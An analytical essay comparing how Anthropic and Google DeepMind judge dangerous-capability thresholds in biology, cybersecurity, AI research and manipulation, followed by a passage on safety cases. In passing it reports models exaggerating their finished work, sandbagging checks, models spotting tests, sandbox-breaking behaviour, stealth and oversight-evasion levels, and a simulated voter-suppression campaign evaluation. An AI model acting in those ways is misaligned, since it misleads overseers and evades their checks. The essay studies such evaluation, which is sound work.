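Anthropic ran two automated tests for CB-2, both with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. The tests use unpublished data, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

In the RNA test, the model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an unnamed experiment. It must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score as high as possible. Since 2018 Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. They had two to three hours, compared with two for the model. Anthropic compared the model's mean score over eight attempts with two thresholds, the 75th percentile of the human scores and the best human score. Mythos 5.1 passed the 75th-percentile threshold for both prediction and design. One of its attempts at prediction beat the best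 human score, but Anthropic doesn't report that its mean did.

In the capsid test, Anthropic gives the model 1,000 altered versions of the protein shell, or capsid, of a harmless virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. The model estimates the probability that each version will assemble correctly. Anthropic scores the estimates by AUROC, the chance that the model gives a working shell a higher probability than a faulty one, so guessing scores about 0.5. To pass, the model must do better from its own knowledge than a basic application of ESM-2, an AI model trained on proteins. Mythos 5.1 passed and had the highest score of the models Anthropic compared.

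Anthropic calls both tests "necessary but insufficient" early indicators. A model that failed them would probably lack skills it needed for CB-2, but one that passed might still lack others, such as planning a long project, so the tests could only have ruled out CB-2. That is defensible, because designing a sequence is one of many steps towards a weapon. However, once every new model passes, the tests no longer affect the conclusion. Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 already scored close to Mythos 5.1 on predicting RNA scores. Anthropic has added two measures that separate recent models better, but it has set no thresholds for them.

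### Four disqualifying weaknesses

Anthropic rests its CB-2 decision on four weaknesses, each of which it calls disqualifying.

| Weakness | What the testers found |
|---|---|
| Weak ideation | The model recombined published ideas, rarely offered new ones and kept returning to the same design |
| Poor strategic judgement | It accepted users' framing, made overly optimistic plans and missed how errors compound over many steps |
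| Unreliable accounts of the literature | It almost never invented citations, but sometimes misrepresented what researchers had found |
| Poor technical calibration | It presented guesses about yields and doses as estimates, got some quantities wrong by a factor of about ten and ignored limits on space and staff |

Most of this evidence comes from red teamers' written reports. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers noticed each weakness or how often it appeared. The main numbers are the experts' ratings of how much the model helped, on a scale from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means it is comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offers rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The median rating in biology was 2. Two chemistry experts gave the model a 3, and a third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models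 a 4.

The ratings support the conclusion, because a 4 is close to what the definition of CB-2 requires. Each expert gave one score for the model's help as a whole, so the ratings don't show which weakness mattered most. A biologist who gave a 2 may have wanted better ideas, more reliable figures or both. The same experts rated the scenarios they developed with the model as largely feasible, although this partly reflects their own guidance.

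Some of the evidence conflicts with the list. Anthropic writes that the model extends a user's framing instead of challenging it, but the company's STEM fellows, who tried to design a dangerous agent with the model's help, reported that it pushed back on weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad. Their experience doesn't overturn the conclusion, because they needed their own expertise to ask useful questions and their finished plans had large gaps. But it suggests that the model's judgement varied with the task or the user, and Anthropic doesn't discuss the difference.

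A more serious problem is that the experts mostly used an earlier, helpful-only version of the model, while the automated tests for CB-2 used the final model. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses are somewhat worse in the earlier version, so the evidence that outweighed the test scores came from a version that was probably worse at the skills in question. Anthropic says that it saw similar weaknesses in the final model and that the difference between versions modestly reduces its confidence. It could have measured that difference by giving some of the same experts the final model for tasks the model wouldn't refuse.

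MCNAIR independently reviewed the decision and also concludes that it depends mostly on the model's failures in red teaming. This evidence is expensive to collect and hard for another group to repeat. Anthropic also lists uplift trials as evidence but reports no separate results from them.

### The tabletop exercise

The strongest evidence against Anthropic's conclusion comes from an exercise it ran with Frontier Design Group. Five biologists with PhDs each worked with a specialist in using language models. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered version of the rice blast fungus. Independent experts then graded the plans.

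The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure and had the highest score for innovation. Seven of nine participants said they couldn't have completed the task without the model. Frontier Design Group concluded that generalists had largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario, and Anthropic agrees.

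The exercise was too small to establish that the model lets generalists match specialists, which would suggest that it can substitute for scarce expertise. The two specialist teams could have placed among the five in ten ways, so they would have taken the top two places by luck one time in ten even if their training made no difference. No ranking could have shown a difference at the usual 5% level of significance, so the failure to find one is weak evidence that the generalists did as well as the specialists.

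The exercise also set a lower standard than CB-2. The specialists had relevant training, but Anthropic doesn't describe them as world-leading, and nobody had to make the plans work in a laboratory. All the teams used the model, so the scores don't show how much it contributed. Specialists did notice a trade-off between resistance genes that the model hadn't flagged, which supports Anthropic's view. Anthropic cites the exercise in the conclusion of its biology section, but only as evidence of weak ideation. It doesn't explain why the generalists' success should count for less, although the small number of teams would have been a good reason.

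### What would have reversed the judgement

Anthropic doesn't state which results would have put Mythos 5.1 above CB-2. The rating scale suggests that a score of 4 might have, but it is unclear whether one expert's 4 would be enough or the median would have to reach 4.

The word "disqualifying" suggests a stricter rule. If each weakness is enough to keep a model below the threshold, a model must overcome all four to cross it. Anthropic had considered only two of the four disqualifying in Mythos 5, and red teaming of Mythos 5.1 added the problems with literature and calibration. Learning from new evidence is sensible, but if evaluators can add to the list after testing, a model can improve on every known weakness and still fall short because of a new one. Anthropic could limit this by publishing the list before the tests.

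Some of the four weaknesses seem to justify the decision better than others. The definition of CB-2 assumes a well-resourced team, which could employ people to check citations, doses and laboratory plans. That work takes expertise, but not the rare kind that CB-2 is about. Ideation and strategic judgement are much closer to what a world-leading specialist contributes. If Mythos 5.1 had been strong in both but still made mistakes with figures, the case for keeping it below CB-2 would have been much weaker.

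The decision affected the safeguards less than it might appear to. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the expanded safeguards that restrict biology research with dangerous uses, as it had done for Mythos 5, even though neither model had a CB-2 rating. This is an advantage of Anthropic's approach, because uncertainty about the threshold led to extra protection. But Anthropic doesn't explain in the card what else a CB-2 rating would have required, so readers can't tell what depended on the rating.

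### Virus shells at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies tested whether their models could predict how changes to a virus's shell would affect it. Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's test, while Astra scored below the threshold on OpenAI's. These results don't show that Mythos 5.1 is better at this kind of biology, because neither company reports running the other's test and the two thresholds mean different things.

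Anthropic's pass mark is relative to a tool that researchers already have. Its model had to beat a basic use of an existing protein model, without access to that protein model or to any examples with known answers. A pass shows that Anthropic's model has useful knowledge of its own, but not that it is good enough to help with a weapon. Anthropic also has no human scores for comparison. OpenAI's threshold, though preliminary, is closer to an estimate of how much ability would be dangerous.

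Anthropic also tested its models in four other conditions. In one they could use ESM-2, and in the others they could train their own protein model on public data. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 when the data included shells from a different type of the virus, which could mislead a model that relied on them too heavily. Anthropic examined both models' reasoning, found that they handled the misleading data sensibly, and concluded that the lower score did not indicate reduced ability. None of these conditions affected the pass, because the pass mark applies only when the model works from its own knowledge. For a well-resourced team, a model's ability to use existing tools well seems at least as relevant as its own knowledge.

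The companies also use the results differently. OpenAI's conclusion depended on Astra crossing no threshold, so a pass on the virus-shell test could have been decisive. Anthropic treats a pass as a reason to look at other evidence. Mythos 5.1's results would not have ruled out the higher level under a rule like OpenAI's. If OpenAI had used Anthropic's rule, it could have kept Astra below Critical even with a passing score, provided its experts had found serious weaknesses.

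### Whether the model can automate AI research

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress that probably results from automating research. Anthropic looks for progress at twice the earlier pace, sustained over time and attributable to AI.

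Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1 in their daily work before its release, and it didn't seem close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones. Anthropic calls this "the most significant factor" in judging whether the model could replace researchers. The model often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how much it had finished, ignored important instructions and repeated actions that weren't working. Daily use covers far more kinds of work than a benchmark, including work with unclear goals and changing plans. But staff who know a model's habits may judge it by its most annoying mistakes, and they have a stake in the answer.

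In Anthropic's CoBench test, a model receives the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, possibly much more. Mythos 5.1 scored below 85%. A score that low comes close to ruling out that a model could replace the staff, but a higher score would not show that it could, because the model might still be unable to choose a good research question.

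Anthropic trusts its staff's impressions more than the CoBench ranking. Opus 5 scored slightly higher, but the company's sense is that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 scored lower because it ran shorter investigations within the same budget. This may be true, but the difference in scores didn't affect the conclusion, since neither model was close to replacing researchers.

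To assess acceleration, Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 (95% interval 158.20 to 169.00), Opus 5 scored 160.73 and Mythos 5 scored 159.46. Mythos 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 1.25 points, but its interval is almost 11 points wide. According to Mowshowitz, a five-point increase roughly doubles the chance of success at a given task, so the interval covers about two doublings. He thinks the real error is usually smaller than the official one.

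The recent models all scored above the older trend line by a similar margin. Anthropic concluded in September that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in April, and then continued at its earlier pace. The index can't show what caused the jump, because it would rise in the same way whether Anthropic had hired more researchers, bought more chips or used its models to do more of the work. In April, Anthropic had attributed the gains to advances by human researchers, according to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card.

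A system card for one released model is also poorly suited to assessing acceleration, because the company's own research may depend on stronger models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the August risk report covered an internal model that seemed more powerful than the best Mythos model at the time. The measures of Anthropic's overall research speed therefore matter more than any score for Mythos 5.1.

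### What a reader can check

Earlier cards included automated tests of AI research tasks. Recent models outscored the best humans on many of them, so Anthropic no longer treats the results as a significant part of its decision and didn't run the tests on Mythos 5.1. It said in its August risk report that it was less confident than before, partly because its most concrete tests were saturated. The remaining evidence is harder for outsiders to check.

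| Evidence | What Anthropic published | What a reader lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use by staff | A summary of typical mistakes | Specific examples and how often they occurred |
| CoBench | The method, a chart of scores and the 85% mark | The problems and the models' answers |
| Version of the Epoch index | Scores, intervals and a trend chart | The internal benchmark results behind them |
| Measures of research speed | The conclusion that none shows a sustained doubling due to AI | Many of the measures themselves |

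Readers can check whether the conclusion follows from the published evidence, but not whether that evidence is accurate or complete. The redacted measures matter most because they directly concern acceleration. Anthropic also admits that its indicators lag, so it would struggle to detect a very recent change.

In November, the research group METR, which had seen both versions of the August risk report, said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also said that the redactions limited the estimates it could publish. The public version therefore gave readers less reason to worry than the private one did. Anthropic's rating could still be right, since acceleration could be greater than the public report suggested and still fall short of a doubling.

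Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give others "a road map" for going faster. That is a good reason to withhold methods, particularly for a company that worries about the pace of AI. It is a weaker reason to withhold the size of the speed-up, since a competitor could learn little from that about how to achieve it.

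METR had already reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, with access to five passages that the public version omitted. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. It based its agreement on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. An expert judgement can therefore be right even when the published argument for it is too weak, but people who read only the report could not have known whether this one was right.

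### An inconclusive result on influence campaigns

Anthropic's test of influence campaigns shows how the company treats a score that seems to cross a threshold. The model runs a campaign on imitation social media platforms over several simulated weeks. In one scenario it tries to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other to deepen political divisions. The environment bans some of its accounts and limits its activity to test whether it can adapt. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 had median scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 24.0 and 23.5 for Mythos 5.

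These scores fell within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, the higher of its two levels for harmful manipulation. To reach Tier 2, a model must be able to run deceptive campaigns from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over time without their noticing.

Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive partly because the targets were simulated. This is a strong objection, because Tier 2 requires that people trust the model and keep a new belief, and a simulated user can't show whether a real person would do either. Anthropic's other reason was that the test was saturated. This is a weaker objection, because a high score on a saturated test is still evidence of ability. Saturation would matter if the Tier 2 range were so close to the maximum score that models of quite different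 ability all reached it, but readers can't check this because Anthropic doesn't publish the range.

Anthropic knew before it ran the test that the targets weren't human. If no score could establish Tier 2, the company could have said so in advance and explained that a score in the range would lead to tests with people. The ordinary versions of the model refused to run the campaigns, and Anthropic says it is developing a more realistic evaluation and continuing to improve its safeguards. These are sensible responses, but the company doesn't say what it will do if new models keep scoring in the range before the new test is ready.

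### The change of conclusion in November

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on November 9. Anthropic again concluded that the model was below CB-2 in biology, but the evidence was more informative. The new tabletop exercise had 16 participants in each of two scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No submission has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

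Anthropic could use either figure to set a falsification condition. For example, it could announce that a feasibility score of 6 would trigger a CB-2 rating unless it found a fault in the exercise. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below CB-2, but doubts that this method would detect in advance the model that crosses the threshold, because each model improves only modestly on the last.

In AI research, Anthropic now found that a change of slope fitted the scores better than the single jump it had described two months earlier. It estimated that AI progress had accelerated 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When Anthropic recalculated the figure 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more. The company still concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz objects that nobody can confidently rule out a doubling from these results.

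He is right about the confidence, but the conclusion also depends on what caused the acceleration. The 1.88 appears to measure how fast capabilities are improving, whatever the cause, while the threshold applies only to the part that comes from AI. If extra computing power caused some of the acceleration, AI's share would be smaller. The 32 results above 2 also do not amount to a 32% probability. In the September card, Anthropic produced its intervals by leaving out different benchmarks. This method shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of tests but misses other sources of error.

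Anthropic's evidence was too weak either to show that AI had doubled the pace of progress or to rule it out, so the standard of proof was decisive. For CB-1, Anthropic treats a model as dangerous when it can't be sure, and OpenAI did the same when it applied Critical safeguards to Astra before finishing its assessment. Anthropic doesn't explain why AI research should have a different standard.

A day after the release, Anthropic updated the document it had filed with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz quotes the company as saying in that document that it has met the threshold for AI research, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy applies when Anthropic observes or expects the acceleration, so the company could reach this conclusion without changing its assessment of Mythos 5.2. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach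 the AI self-improvement threshold* likewise reports that the company had not found any current model to be over the threshold. Readers of the system card alone would have missed the company's more important conclusion, that it had met the threshold.

Test results for the new models are also harder to interpret. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. The company also draws on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing. Weighing such different evidence takes judgement, and a fixed pass mark on any one test would leave behaviour in ordinary use just as hard to predict.

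### Overall judgement or fixed rules

Anthropic's DNA test is a good argument for expert judgement. The model designs pieces of DNA that could assemble into a dangerous virus without alerting the companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten viruses, and even Anthropic's "low concern" mark requires all ten. A fixed rule would count this result as reassuring, even though Anthropic found that the automatic scoring can reject designs that might work and accept some that would not produce a virus. Anthropic plans to retire the test. Experts can discount a misleading result like this, whether it overstates or understates the risk.

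If a fixed rule had treated scores above the best human on the now-saturated tests of AI research as proof that a model could replace researchers, Anthropic's models would have crossed the threshold some time ago. Its staff's experience and Epoch AI's finding that leading models fell short of its standard for employees both suggest that this would have been wrong. Judgement can also make a rating more severe. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment after the cybersecurity incidents, although it thought its formal arguments probably still supported a lower one.

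One argument for fixed rules is that Anthropic sells the models it rates, and a higher rating could bring delays or expensive safeguards. Even honest experts at the company may find it easier to accept reasons for a convenient conclusion. If the company sets a rule before testing, there is less room for this bias, and outsiders can check the result.

Rules with a fixed threshold also protect against gradual change, because the threshold doesn't move with each new model and small improvements eventually add up enough to cross it. In assessing AI research capability, Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5, then Mythos 5.1 with both. If each model seems only slightly more capable than the last, evaluators may keep the old rating every time, even if the total change is large. Mowshowitz has the same worry about Anthropic's arguments on misalignment, which each card updates by describing what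 is different about the new model.

However, a company can rewrite its own rules, as Anthropic did with CB-2. It can also adjust a model to keep a number under a threshold. Mowshowitz thinks it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened parts of Mythos 5.2 to keep its estimate below 2, though the only evidence he gives is that an earlier version was better at AI research.

Only one of Anthropic's two determinations has a numerical threshold. In AI research, the company had committed to a factor of two, so Mowshowitz could compare its published estimate with that figure and dispute the conclusion in detail. In biology, he could only agree with the decision and ask where the threshold was. A published threshold is therefore useful even if the company can overrule it.

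Anthropic could commit in advance to how it would interpret certain results and still let its experts discount a bad test. For instance, it could announce that two ratings of 4 from its biology experts would mean CB-2 unless it published its reasons for deciding otherwise. It could apply the same rule if generalists matched world-leading specialists in a larger exercise. Critics would then know which results Anthropic could not overrule without explanation, and could judge whether its reasons were good enough.

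## Google DeepMind's Gemini reports: alert thresholds that call for more testing

Anthropic's experts overruled two test scores that pointed towards a higher level of danger. Google DeepMind, the Google division that develops the Gemini models, allows for this situation in its rules. A high score on an early test leads to further assessment, and only that assessment determines whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. Readers therefore need to see the evidence from the further assessment as well as the score that triggered it.

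### The two steps

Google DeepMind (2024) announced the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The company promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a Critical Capability Level, its term for a capability threshold. Under the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), a model reaches the cybersecurity level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

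Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level, which may draw on test scores, expert opinion and other information. When a model crosses the threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts if necessary. Google may conclude that the model has reached the level, that it has not, or that it cannot rule this out. In the last case, it applies safeguards as a precaution. An alert at Google only starts this assessment, whereas OpenAI treated three passes out of four in biology as enough to rate Astra High.

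Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cybersecurity in spring 2025, but Google concluded that the model was below the critical level. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reports that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the same alert threshold in August, and possibly another for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The article describes this as crossing "a critical threshold", which shows how easily readers can confuse the alert threshold with the critical level.

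### Eleven challenges out of twelve, then none out of thirteen

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes both steps for that model. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any critical level.

| Area | Main result | Alert reached? |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Accurate answers, but too little detail or novelty to help much | No |
| Cybersecurity | 11 of 12 older hard challenges, 0 of 13 newer ones | Yes |
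| Harmful manipulation | More persuasive than flashcards, but not measurably more than Gemini 2.5 Pro | No |
| AI research | Score "substantially below" the alert on five engineering tasks | No |

The older cybersecurity challenges each test a single skill, such as writing an attack for a known flaw. The Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12 hard ones. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, which put it above the alert threshold. Google then tested it on 13 newer challenges that simulate whole attacks with several stages. The model completed none, which Google took as confirmation that it was below the critical level.

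The count of 11 is generous. Gemini 3 Pro solved two of the challenges by unintended shortcuts, and Google counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly. Google also counts a challenge as solved if any of the model's 75 attempts succeeds. A model with a 4% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once 95% of the time. Like OpenAI's refusal adjustment, this scoring is cautious because it is more likely to overstate the model's capability than to understate it.

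The score of zero mattered more to the conclusion, but Google published less about it. Google called the result preliminary, left it out of its chart and said it hoped to report more details in future. It didn't say how far the model got in each attack, or how many completed challenges would have put the model at the critical level.

Partial progress matters because the critical level concerns help for human attackers, who can do the remaining steps themselves. Google's own method takes account of this. It studied at least ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, divided each into seven phases and asked one or two specialists what each phase cost. It then estimated how much of each phase AI could automate. In outline,

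share of cost saved = (c₁a₁ + … + c₇a₇) ÷ (c₁ + … + c₇),

where c is the cost of a phase and a is the proportion that AI could automate. A model that could automate only one phase would fail every end-to-end challenge. But if that phase made up 40% of the cost, the model would save an attacker 40%. Google used its cost estimates to interpret the test results, but the report doesn't give them, or the saving that would count as critical. A reader can't get from 0 out of 13 to the conclusion without those figures.

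Outside testers gave the conclusion some support. They found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at certain well-defined tasks but still struggled with hard ones. Google doesn't name these testers or give their scores.

A conclusion based on a model's failures also depends on whether the model tried. Google ran automated checks for deliberate underperformance in every area and found none. It describes an additional manual search only for AI research and misalignment, although some transcripts showed that the model recognized it was in an artificial environment.

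In the other areas, Google treated the absence of an alert as decisive. For AI research, it used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of engineering problems that take people several hours. Google argued that a model with a low score on such a narrow set of tasks was unlikely to speed up AI research as a whole. This is a good argument while scores are low, but Google did not publish the overall alert threshold or how far below it the model was.

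In the manipulation study, 610 people either talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them or read flashcards with common arguments. Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than the flashcards on most measures, but did not differ significantly from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro is reassuring only if that model was safely below the critical level, so the distance from the alert threshold matters more. Google says the results did not come near the threshold, again without giving the number.

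### A stronger model below the alert

The threshold itself may have been decisive for CBRN weapons. Google at first could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level, but further analysis ruled this out. In September 2025, Google revised its framework to focus on the harm a model might add in the real world, rather than mainly on its abilities. Under the revised framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold that Deep Think had reached.

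Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Deep Think on questions about cloning DNA, and its score on a virology troubleshooting test was not significantly different, so it might well have crossed the old alert threshold too. Google could have settled this by rating the model under both versions of the alert, as Anthropic could have done when it reworded its threshold for new weapons.

Google had a reasonable case for the new approach. Experts compared the model's help with what an attacker could find on the web and found that the model mostly saved time. Outside testers found that people with less technical training got little benefit and were sometimes worse off. That finding is directly relevant to the critical level, which concerns attackers with low to medium resources. Google also cited preliminary results from a laboratory trial with novices, but it gave no figures, and the trial used Gemini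 2.5 Pro rather than Gemini 3 Pro. Google kept its CBRN safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro, so the change of alert had little immediate effect on them.

### How wide the margin should be

Google sets alerts "marginally earlier" than critical levels, in case a model reaches the critical level before the next full assessment. For a score that rises steadily, the highest safe alert would be

alert = critical level − (progress per month × months until the next assessment) − measurement error.

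Suppose scores rise by three points a month, the next assessment is six months away and scores may be off by five points. The alert would have to be at least 23 points below the critical level. Google says it may test more often or move its alerts if progress speeds up, but it doesn't publish such an estimate. One would be hard to make because the alert is partly a score, while the critical level is a written description of harm.

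The cybersecurity results suggest that the actual margin between the alert threshold and the critical level was wide. The Gemini 2.5 models had reached the alert threshold and solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 and was still below the critical level. If Google kept the same alert threshold, the margin was more than five challenges. That may be prudent, because one generation of models gained five challenges. Part of that gain may have come from better tools and longer attempts, which Google says prevent a strict comparison.

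Google assesses each new frontier model before its first external release, apart from some low-risk releases to trusted testers, so it may notice a sudden jump in capability then. The margin matters more for later versions of the same model, which may not get a full assessment, and for giving Google time to prepare safeguards.

### When every new model passes

Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cybersecurity alert as well, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, and Google again placed it below the critical level. The alert had by then gone off for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. How much an alert should change a reader's mind depends on the ratio

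P(alert | at the critical level) ÷ P(alert | below it).

If nearly every new model sets off the alert, both probabilities are close to 1, and so is their ratio. Google must then investigate further, but readers can infer almost nothing from the alert about what Google will find.

Google had expected the older challenges to become inadequate and had developed the harder set before it needed it. This solves the problem for Google's own experts, but readers also need Google to state what score on the new set would be worrying. For instance, it could announce that three completed attacks out of 13 would count as a second alert.

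Google's framework also lets it raise an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, provided that the risk is acceptable and the model's abilities remain "distant" from the critical level. But alert thresholds are supposed to be only marginally below that level, so raising one on these grounds implies that Google had set it too low. That may be true, particularly for a new type of test, but a company could also use the provision to dismiss an inconvenient alert. Publishing the old and new thresholds and the reason for the change would help readers tell the difference.

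### Gemini 4 Argon

The conclusion changed in October 2026 with Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. In the summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it cannot rule out that the model, without safeguards, is "approaching" the critical levels for cybersecurity and biological weapons. Google says the same about a lower level for stealth and situational awareness, the abilities to get around basic oversight and to exploit details of the model's own situation.

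The new wording oddly combines "approaching" with "cannot rule out". For uncertain cases, Google previously said it could not rule out that a model was at the critical level. An alert already indicates that a model is approaching that level, so the new wording could describe a model that has only set off an alert or one that may have gone further. Mowshowitz also finds the report's table of thresholds confusing.

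In April 2026, Google introduced the lower type of threshold, called a Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is significant but not severe. The tracked level for stealth has almost the same wording as a level that Google called critical in the Gemini 3 Pro report. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges, and Google found it below the critical level. A model that met this definition would now reach only a tracked level, which doesn't require the structured safety argument that a critical level does. But the change didn't only relax the requirements, because the new level has an explicit rule for accepting the risk, which the earlier, exploratory level lacked.

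For AI research, Google no longer relies on a single benchmark. Version 3.1 allows it to use evidence of how much AI speeds up Google's own work, on the grounds that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into this than Google does. In the Argon report, Google finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although models are automating some parts of the work. Google's approach resembles Anthropic's and is just as hard for outsiders to check.

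Once Google can't rule out a dangerous ability, its decision to release a model depends more on the safeguards. For Argon, it added a system that monitors the model's actions as an agent and responds to problems. Under the framework, Google can consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, and whether other public models are similarly capable but less protected. If they are, Google considers the added risk from its own release probably low. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but it means that a competitor's weaker safeguards could be decisive in Google's conclusion.

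Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, about two weeks after its report on Argon. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports that Carbon scored 71.0% on a test of fixing security flaws, on which Argon had scored 68%, and that Google first offered Carbon to a limited group of cyber defenders. The framework calls for a new assessment when a later version's gains could undermine the reasons for accepting its risk. Even a modest gain could matter if Argon was approaching the cybersecurity level, but readers don't know how close it was.

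### Late reports and long ones

Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, apparently violating its public commitments. These included a promise, made at a summit in Seoul the year before, to disclose its models' abilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It also said the model was still experimental, according to Android Police's *Google Gemini's frenzied AI releases seem to sideline AI safety reports*. That defence is weak, because Google was already offering the model to free users. The card for the earlier Gemini 2.0 Flash was also late.

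Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (May 2025) explained that the company would publish one detailed technical report per model family, after general availability. Under this policy, outsiders could not question Google's conclusion until many people were already using the model, although testing can protect users even if the results are not public.

Google was quicker with Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach on October 13. Selected cyber defenders had access earlier, including to a version without cybersecurity guardrails, as Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reported on October 1. The framework allows small releases like this without a full assessment if Google's internal reviewers accept the risk.

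The reports have also grown, from 25 pages for Gemini 3 Pro to 217 for Argon. Google says it expanded them because managing the risks of fast-moving AI requires more transparency and accountability to the public. Mowshowitz welcomes the length but found the Argon report frustrating, because it often focused on the wrong details and gave scores he couldn't interpret. He also accuses Google of switching between older models in its comparisons so that Argon always comes out ahead, most clearly in the tests of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The assessment against the critical level has about eleven pages on manipulation but only about two on cybersecurity, where Google could not rule out that the model was getting close to that level.

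## Safety cases: tying each piece of evidence to a claim

Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro completed none of 13 simulated attacks, but it didn't publish all its reasoning from that score to a conclusion about real attackers. In a safety case, a developer writes this kind of reasoning down by stating a main claim about a system's safety, dividing it into smaller claims and attaching evidence to each one. Engineers already write safety cases for healthcare, high-rise buildings and machine learning in cars, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to write them for AI models.

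### What goes into a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components of a safety case: an argument, evidence, an objective and a scope. The objective has to be that the system is safe enough, so it isn't sufficient to show that the developer followed a standard or used the best available tests. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, since a case for a chatbot may fail once the same model can run commands on a company's computers. Whoever writes the case must also explain why the evidence is relevant and sufficient, which system cards often fail to do.

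Safety case authors often use a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. As *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes it, the author begins with a broad claim, such as that a model can't help cyberattackers, and splits it until each part is specific enough to support with evidence. The author then gives an argument for why the evidence supports the claim, and records "defeaters", which are reasons the claim might be false or unsupported despite the evidence.

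### A small example

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model will not enable novices to break into company networks. It argues that the model can't break in by itself (claim A) and that a novice can't make up for what the model lacks (claim B), and both claims must be true for the conclusion to follow.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A | Test 1: the model failed on the developer's simulated network | The software linking the model to the network didn't hold it back |
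| A | Test 2: the model failed on an outside tester's simulated network | The same, because the tester used the same software |
| B | Trial: novices with the model did no better than novices with a search engine | The volunteers were similar to real attackers |

Without the trial, claim B has no support and the conclusion no longer follows. Claim A would still have support if either test 1 or test 2 were removed. The trial is therefore decisive, while neither test is decisive alone. A plain list of three reassuring results would not have shown this difference.

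The two tests support claim A less well than they seem to, because they use the same software. Suppose that a model capable of breaking in would still have a 10% chance of failing each test. If the errors were independent, it would fail both only 1% of the time. But let s be the chance that the software spoils both tests, and q the chance that a test goes wrong for reasons of its own. Then

chance of failing both = s + (1 − s) × q².

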